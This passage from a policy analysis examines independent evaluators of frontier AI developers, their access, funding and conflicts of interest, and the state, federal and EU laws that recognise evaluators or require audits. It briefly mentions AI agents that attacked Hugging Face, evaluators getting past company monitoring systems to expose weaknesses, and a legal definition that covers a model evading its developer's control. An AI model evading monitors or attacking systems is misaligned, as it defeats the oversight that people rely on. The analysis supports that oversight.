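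Tadepalli (2026) thinks in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. The argument uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human and AI combined, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubled the labour while computing power stayed the same, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If computing power also doubled, progress would be twice as fast. Labour would then account for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and AI's share would be smaller if some of the added labour came from new hiring.

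Tadepalli expects companies to add computing power as AI makes their researchers more productive, because researchers with more ideas need more machines to test them. One could therefore count the extra computing power as an indirect effect of AI, which would bring the share back towards METR's figure. The disagreement matters more for policy, because if progress depends heavily on computing power, limiting how much companies use for research would slow them down even if their AI researchers kept improving. Tadepalli favours such limits.

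Outsiders can't easily settle the question because they can't repeat METR's analysis. METR saw internal data on computing power, but Anthropic regards such data as commercially sensitive and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can still criticise METR's reasoning, as Tadepalli does.

### Does OpenAI's arrangement keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four partners and notes that the company invited them voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do meet the accord, but fears that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker of its two promises. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

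Mowshowitz is harshest about Goodfire, whose work looks to him like ordinary contracting. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Goodfire has some independence from OpenAI, since it will publish some of what it learns and reportedly rejected OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. But its task is to help OpenAI debug its training, which should not count as an independent check on the company.

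In OpenAI's defence, a first phase with defined questions is easier to finish, and Apollo doesn't need all of the company's files to test four claims. But limiting the questions risks leaving out important ones, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that evaluators should get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. OpenAI could adopt that rule in its next phase without giving evaluators access to everything on the first day.

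### Can employees speak freely?

Conversations with staff are among the main advantages of working inside a company, but OpenAI's terms bar Apollo from publishing information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for seeking confirmation, since employees can be wrong and an evaluator shouldn't present office gossip as a finding. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo must tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people knew about a problem, their managers could guess who mentioned it, and cautious employees will anticipate that.

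The risk grows if staff believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired. If a company fired researchers it accused of passing information to an evaluator, even with good grounds, their colleagues might stop talking to evaluators because they wouldn't know exactly what they were allowed to share. The open letter doesn't fully address this problem, because its signatories want candid one-to-one conversations but ask for protection from retaliation only for evaluators, not for the employees who talk to them. A written list of what staff may discuss, with a promise not to punish anyone for discussing it, would be an easy improvement.

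### Access without authority

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. He objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges considers the comparison badly misleading because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

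METR can't stop a training run or a release, and Anthropic could decline to renew its arrangement with METR. But METR has some influence through publicity, and this has worked at least once. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, then updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. It published both reviews and explained how they differed. So an outside evaluator without formal powers can apparently get a developer to revise a safety document. It is much less certain that it could get one to delay a valuable product.

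Charnock and colleagues propose some intermediate steps. A named senior employee would be accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would publish which recommendations it meant to adopt. These steps need no new law and would make a refusal to act visible, but the company would still make the final decision.

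Developers who let evaluators in also risk exposing trade secrets, a bigger worry now that METR works inside two competing companies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic provides company-owned equipment, which should reduce the danger from such attacks. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can work elsewhere.

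### Access is not yet evidence

Brookings titled its September article on the pledges "In AI evaluation, access is not evidence" and asked how anyone could ensure that the results would be useful. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR agreement that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

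METR's assessment at Anthropic supports this criticism. After eleven weeks, with interviews and extensive internal data, METR still would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Better access would probably not have narrowed that range much, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers had no agreed way to measure research speed and were unsure how to interpret the evidence they already had.

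Testing monitoring systems was a simpler task. An evaluator who gets past a monitor has shown that it can fail, and the company can confirm the weakness and fix it. For now, embedded evaluators are likely to be much better at finding particular faults like this than at judging whether a company as a whole is safe. Developers should invite them in to find such faults without waiting for the science to improve, but an evaluator's general reassurance about a company deserves more caution, even when the evaluator had good access.

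## Who pays evaluators, and conflicts of interest

An evaluator can depend on a developer for fees, free use of its models, or permission to run future evaluations. Any of these can influence what the evaluator reports, even without bribery or lying.

### How money influences findings

In an issuer-pays arrangement, a company chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. Suppose an audit firm earns $500,000 for each audit of an AI developer and expects five more from the same client. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 10 percentage points, writing it costs the firm an average of $250,000 in future fees. This incentive can bias an audit without the auditors being conscious of it, if they give the client the benefit of the doubt on close calls, which are common in AI evaluation.

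Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that research on financial auditing has found a systematic bias towards results that managers like. Their best-known example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

Letting developers choose their assessors can distort results even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe and each assessor has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If the developer must accept one assessor's verdict, the model will wrongly pass 20% of the time. If the developer can hire three and publish only the report it likes best, it will get at least one pass 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), assuming the assessors err independently. Lenient assessors will also tend to win more work than strict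 ones, so the market can become more lenient without any assessor lowering its standards.

Evaluators who charge nothing may still fear losing access to models. METR, for example, can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Wijk and colleagues say a similar worry influenced how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that didn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to another, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Securities backed by risky subprime mortgages therefore got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings. The value of the securities collapsed when the housing market did.

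The government had officially designated these credit rating agencies, but this didn't change who paid them. The same could happen with AI evaluators if a state checks their qualifications and then lets developers choose among them. Investors also found it hard to check the loans behind a security, just as an AI company's customers can't examine its training records.

The credit rating agencies also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an agency with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake. The comparison fits commercial AI assessors better than it fits METR, which charges no fees and so has no sales to lose. Issuers still pay for most credit ratings, so even a disaster may not end an arrangement that suits the companies that pay.

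### An experiment with environmental auditors

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many factories to have a private firm audit their pollution every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

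The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in several ways:

- Factories could no longer choose their auditors, because the researchers assigned them at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
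- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors had reported many readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

The factories' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives were a more likely cause of the false reports than incompetence or bad character.

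Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each would have achieved alone. A government that adopted central payment without the repeat measurements might benefit much less.

### Which parts would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because a fund can pay an AI evaluator as simply as it can pay an environmental auditor. A fixed fee would stop evaluators from competing to offer the cheapest and least thorough test.

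Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do much the same job. Few groups can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and experts in deception by models can't easily replace them. An administrator could draw lots among the qualified groups. Sometimes there might be only one or two, but even a draw between two would take the choice away from the developer.

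Another team could check some AI tests by running the same benchmark on the same checkpoint or rescoring the stored transcripts, which would expose careless or invented results. To allow reruns, the developer would have to keep the checkpoint available, which it may not want to do. OpenAI, for instance, shut down the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Judgements are much harder to check than measurements. METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic was so uncertain that a second team could have reached quite a different figure without proving METR wrong. A fund also could not pay bonuses for accuracy on such questions, because nobody knows the right answer.

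The factories had another reason to respond, since Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them. An honest report about an AI model may achieve less where no law sets a limit. There may also be less room for improvement, because Gujarat's auditors were reporting false numbers on a large scale and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this.

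### Where evaluators get their money

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. The EU's AI Office also pays it a small amount for technical advice. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about $2 million per employee, based on Gyges's figure of roughly 35 employees. The commitments may cover several years, but they make it much easier for METR to refuse a developer's money.

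METR has also tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier online post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says it cannot accept donations from frontier AI company employees or at their direction. This is a clear improvement, although the rule as stated there doesn't mention investors or former employees.

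Some other evaluators rely heavily on a single donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from the foundation since March 2025, totaling $34.6 million. About two thirds of that came in one grant in October 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has also given $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

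Much of the next wave of donations may come from people who got rich from AI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

A donor of this kind has less influence than a paying client, because donors don't usually decide which model to test or approve the report. An evaluator also seems unlikely to soften a finding to protect the value of a donor's shares. A fall in AI share prices is a more realistic danger, because it could reduce evaluators' income just when developers were under the most pressure to save money on safety.

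Free computing links evaluators to developers more directly. AI companies charge for their models by the token, and METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that METR can't call itself independent if it refuses cash but accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. METR's founder also listed free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

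Free tokens differ somewhat from cash, since METR can't use them to pay salaries. An evaluator also has to use a model to test it, and it would be odd to make a non-profit pay for that. The case for free tokens is weaker when METR uses them for its other research. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably pay for at least some of those tokens itself.

Fees create the most obvious conflict. Apollo charges developers a market rate, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it is also the largest user of Claude Code, so it may depend on Anthropic operationally.

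Evaluators may also have products to sell. Transluce, a non-profit, offers Docent, software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If a developer became a major customer, Transluce would have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, raised similar concerns about companies that both prepare data for AI and rank models, such as Scale AI. They argued that such evaluators can produce biased results even when they act in good faith.

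A developer may also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score on the benchmark. The score may have been fair, but readers couldn't judge that without knowing about the arrangement.

### AEF-1's conflict rules and their gaps

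The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard bans developers from controlling their evaluators, but otherwise mostly requires only disclosure of conflicts of interest. Evaluators must state on its checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. They must also disclose any stake that a competitor holds in them. The rules cover shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly.

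Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questioned whether the Forum's members were independent at all. People involved in the Forum pointed to AEF-1 in response. On 3 December, Bak-Coleman published a detailed criticism of AEF-1.

One complaint is that AEF-1 covers only jobs people hold at the time of the evaluation. Scientific journals usually ask about recent jobs too, and *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to a researcher, now listed on METR's staff page, who had left OpenAI by September 2025. Eight months later, METR credited this researcher in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

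Bak-Coleman also notes that a co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and that OpenAI lists this person as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce tested. Transluce's results for GPT-4o were unflattering, but readers would still want to know about the connection.

Former employees can be very useful evaluators because they know how a company works and where to look for problems. They may also be biased against a company they left unhappily. Both are reasons to disclose the connection, but not to ban former employees from evaluation work.

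A pending job offer is more worrying than a past job, because the evaluator still has something to gain. According to Bak-Coleman, someone who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He also reports that METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct because the question doesn't cover job talks. METR doesn't appear to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from the disclosures METR published with the assessment.

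METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a stricter test than AEF-1. As quoted by Bak-Coleman, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many people would trust an assessment less if one of its main authors hoped to work for the company, but job talks would matter much less if the person had only checked some figures.

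To show how AEF-1 handles relatives, Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then assesses the company. The sister is neither a spouse nor a dependant, so no question on the checklist specifically covers her shares. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator would presumably mention the shares, but a checklist is most useful for catching evaluators who would rather not disclose a conflict.

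The rules on competitors have a similar gap. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

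AEF-1 also doesn't require evaluators to find out whether their donors own shares in AI companies. Checking would be impractical for an evaluator with hundreds of small donors, but easy for one that gets most of its money from a single foundation.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about jobs and consulting over the past four years, current job negotiations, shares held by close relatives, and the AI investments of any donor who provides more than, say, a tenth of the evaluator's income. Bak-Coleman's examples are good reasons to make these changes, but none shows that a conflict altered a finding.

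Almost every invited evaluator fears losing future access, so disclosing this wouldn't help readers tell a compromised evaluator from an honest one. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter bans any payment or other reward that depends on the findings. An invitation to return is arguably such a reward, but a developer can withhold an invitation without giving a reason.

### One social circle

Many evaluators and developers also know each other. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI developers' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell from a general statement whether the people who assessed a particular company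 have friends there.

People also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, who previously advised OpenAI and worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Gyges adds that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and that Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

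Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell had similar ties to the groups that checked them. The comparison is uncomfortable for evaluators, but it leaves out how the field began. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* points out that donors concerned about AI safety supported early evaluators and paid for tests of future dangers that commercial customers wouldn't have bought. Most people who understood frontier models had also built them or knew people who had, so a rule against all such ties would have left almost nobody to do the work.

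These ties could bias the results in either direction. Friendship might make evaluators gentler with a company. But many people in this circle worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that worry might make them too quick to see danger. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks, would presumably consider that second bias a problem too.

The clearest effect of funding may be on which questions evaluators study. If the same few donors support most evaluators, and those donors care most about catastrophic risks, evaluators will do less work on hiring software or AI tutors in schools, even if they are honest about the models they test. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not change this, but funding from people with different priorities would help, as would evaluators from medicine, education and consumer protection.

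### Separating payment from choice

Three proposals would have developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. They differ mainly in who could stop the money.

| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-pays | Nobody, since the developer pays directly | The developer | The developer |
| Donations | The evaluator | The developer, for invited work | Donors |
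| Industry assessment fund | An independent non-profit, from companies that join | The fund | Any member company, by leaving |
| Federal clearinghouse | A federal body, from companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies, by staying out, and the federal government |
| Fund administrator | A separately governed body, through fees required by law | The administrator's allocation committee | Legislators, by changing the law |

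Koivula and Tlaie proposed the industry fund in July 2025. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. Brundage and colleagues think a high-assurance audit of a frontier developer would cost several million dollars a year, so even a $10 million contribution could probably pay for one. The fund would set minimum standards for assessors, approve their methods, and rotate assessors so that none worked with the same company for too long.

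This is the quickest option because it doesn't need a new law. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, could start it by expanding its AI Safety Fund. But a company could respond to a harsh report by refusing to pay the next year's contribution. The fund could partly prevent this by collecting several years' money in advance. Meta did something similar when it put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

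*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Government oversight would make the clearinghouse harder for the industry to control than an industry-created fund. The main weakness is that joining would be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join. Congress could make joining more attractive, for instance by requiring it of companies that sell AI to the government.

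The fund administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose would have the most protection from developers, because the law would require developers to pay. American companies already pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards government reviews of their products since 1992. Under the proposal, a developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

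Evaluators would submit plans for each job, and an allocation committee would compare prices only among plans that met its technical and security requirements. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures would encourage them to exaggerate. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

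The design would also reduce evaluators' fear of losing access, because developers could no longer decide which evaluators to bring back. Disclosure rules can't do this. But the design needs a law, a new institution and more qualified evaluators than currently exist. The allocation committee would also have great power over a small field, and at first its members would probably come from the same social circle as the evaluators. Compulsory fees would still leave the industry some influence. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and drug companies help negotiate the terms.

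AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a model's dangers would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to hire strict evaluators. This could work well for common harms such as bad medical advice, because insurers would soon have enough claims to set sensible prices. It would work less well for a catastrophe, because insurers have no past cases to learn from and the losses could exceed their total assets. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can easily handle AI risks that affect the whole world at once.

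The fund administrator is the best of these designs for frontier models, but it will take years to build. Developers could set up the industry fund much sooner. If they paid several years' contributions in advance, it would be much harder for them to punish an evaluator for a harsh report.

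## Licensing evaluators and requiring audits by law

A legislature can recognise organisations as qualified to evaluate AI, require companies to undergo evaluation, or do both. In September 2026, California passed a law under which the state will officially recognise evaluators, but no developer has to use one. Two months earlier, Illinois had required the largest frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit, without naming anyone to approve the auditors.

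A law that recognizes qualified evaluators but doesn't require audits helps careful companies find a competent evaluator, but careless companies can ignore it. Requiring audits without recognizing evaluators ensures that every covered company is examined, but lets the company pick the least demanding firm that meets the legal conditions.

The table shows the main American measures and the EU's Code of Practice. The details of the two federal proposals come from Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American laws and bills as of October.

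| Measure | Status | Who it covers | Risks | How often | Who approves evaluators | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | Evaluators that apply | Any AI risk | No duty to be evaluated | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from January 2029 | Anyone who audits AI controls that state law requires | Depends on the other law | No duty to be audited | The same agency keeps a register | None |
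| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic | Yearly | Nobody | State fines, but no private lawsuits |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, authorising a pilot | Companies that volunteer | Set by the state | Not fixed | Department of Consumer Protection | "Evidentiary support" for verified companies |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers | Catastrophic | Every six months | Department of Commerce | No shield reported |
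| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Frontier models | Catastrophic | Every six months | CAISI | Evaluators immune except for wilful misconduct |
| EU Code of Practice | In use | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Systemic | For each model, with exceptions | Nobody, though the AI Office is developing a scoring system | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |

### California recognises evaluators

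SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on its findings.

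The law sets no date for the first designation and prescribes no tests. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency has to judge their quality.

AB 1405 is more like an ordinary licensing law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Testing a model's hacking skills or its replies to suicidal users does not seem to count, so METR and Transluce could presumably continue most of their work without registering.

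Registered auditors will face stricter conflict rules than those in AEF-1. For example, nobody may negotiate for a job with a company while working on its audit. An audit firm can't audit its own work or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

A 2025 version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this rule, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job the day after finishing. This is a weakness because hoping for a job can influence people long before they apply for one.

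Licensed accountants don't have to follow these conflict-of-interest rules if they follow their own profession's. The exemption also covers the rule that an audit team must have the specialist knowledge the job requires. Accountants have a general duty of competence, but it was not written for work on frontier models.

Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality. The auditor submits a description of its services, its procedures and any certifications, and the state publishes them with a notice that it isn't endorsing anyone. An IVO designation should give buyers stronger evidence if the agency sets demanding criteria.

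### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit.

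The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

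The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mainly means publishing and following a safety framework. But the developer writes that framework and sets its own danger thresholds. If the framework calls for a biological weapons test before each release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place and that somebody reviewed the result. The Act does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether the test was hard enough, and it does not require the auditor to test the model. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied, even if its framework was weak.

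Auditors will still see far more than the public does. The company must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, though it can restrict note-taking and make them read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

State officials who ask for the report also receive the redacted copy, because the Act lets the company withhold material from them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, but officials may be unable to check the justification.

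The conflict-of-interest rule is also vague. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't specify whether a large commercial relationship counts, so it is unclear whether Accenture, the biggest user of Claude Code, could audit Anthropic. California's AB 1405 mentions business relationships and would be more likely to rule this out.

Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The larger fine is 0.6% of the smallest covered company's revenue, so developers will probably worry more about a bad audit report than about the fine.

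The first audits are more than a year away. If AI time horizons grow at the pace METR estimated, they will be about twelve times as long by then.

### Connecticut and Congress

Connecticut's pilot appears under two bill numbers because section 47 of HB 5222 replaced a similar provision in SB 5, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). HB 5222 became *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

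Under a pilot, Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards set by the state. A policy institute will then evaluate the pilot. The pilot covers AI systems in general, so it could include a hiring tool or a medical assistant. It is the most modest of the enacted schemes for recognising evaluators, but it could produce the first evidence on whether companies will volunteer for verification.

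Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs). A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the state's attorney general license IVOs and revoke a licence if an IVO's methods became obsolete. That condition is sensible because AI tests become outdated quickly, and other states could copy it.

The federal proposals would both license evaluators and require developers to be evaluated. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. The Great American AI Act draft would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the same department.

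CAISI would be a fragile licensing body because of its small budget, rapid changes of director and closeness to the White House. A president who disliked an evaluator's findings might press CAISI to withdraw the evaluator's licence. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the licensing body need not be part of government. ABET, a non-profit, accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals. A similar body for AI evaluators would be better protected from politicians, though it would need equally strong protection from the industry.

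### Europe's duty and its exceptions

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, rights or society. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test these models, besides doing their own tests.

The Code lets a signatory skip the outside test for a given risk in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early but could not find a qualified evaluator, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

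The exception for a failed search makes the definition of "qualified" very important. Almost any consultancy would qualify if the standard were too low, while a standard that is too high would let developers truthfully say that nobody met it.

The EU's AI Office is working on a definition of a qualified, independent evaluator. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations, the European Commission reports. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the relevant field, have the necessary testing skills and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts liked the proposal overall, but raised some concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office published its replies in October and said its views might change.

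Scoring evaluators differs from licensing them because the developer would still choose its evaluator and the AI Office would consider the score when judging compliance. Scores can recognise evaluators that are excellent in one area and ordinary in others, such as a small group of biologists. But if the AI Office simply adds up the scores for each criterion, great expertise could offset a serious conflict of interest. A minimum score for independence would prevent that.

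Some other laws require outside checks of AI products as well as companies. According to Cooley, Vietnam requires audits and independent tests of high-risk AI systems before deployment and after significant changes.

### Checking an evaluator's competence

Buyers struggle to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can find impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't tell whether those people have done this work before. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, and they borrow several ideas from older professions.

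A licensing body could use proficiency testing, as forensic laboratories do to check their analysts. An examiner could hide ten known faults in an AI system, ask evaluators to find them and set a pass mark of eight. An evaluator who usually finds 90% of faults would pass about 93% of the time, and one who finds half would pass about 5% of the time. The examiner could also slip test cases into ordinary work, so that evaluators couldn't make a special effort for the exam. This would be a fair test of skill at finding known kinds of fault, but it would reveal little about whether an evaluator could find a new kind.

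Accreditation means an outside body checks an organisation's staff, procedures and security. International standards already exist for organisations that run proficiency tests and those that audit companies' AI management systems. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each approval to a category of work, so an IVO approved to assess AI classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking ability. A small IVO would need written procedures and conflict declarations, but not a compliance department.

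An inspector could also review finished audits, as the US board that oversees company auditors does. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing a random selection, the most important audits, and those that attract credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions were unsupported would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from taking new work.

Inspection is probably the most valuable of these checks because it examines real work for a paying client. Gujarat's pollution auditors presumably knew how to measure soot, but they reported false readings until somebody repeated the measurements. Neither California law requires routine inspection of audits, and Illinois has no body to carry it out.

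### Questions without a validated method

A competent evaluator can apply a poor method correctly. For example, a multiple-choice biology exam may accurately measure a model's knowledge without showing whether the model would help an amateur do laboratory work. Researchers validate a method by gathering evidence that its results support the conclusions people draw from them.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, published a best-practice document called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers the easiest part of the field, dealing with existing tests that a computer can score, and mostly with tests of what a model can do. It recommends that evaluators compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and avoid tests on which all the best models score about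 the same.

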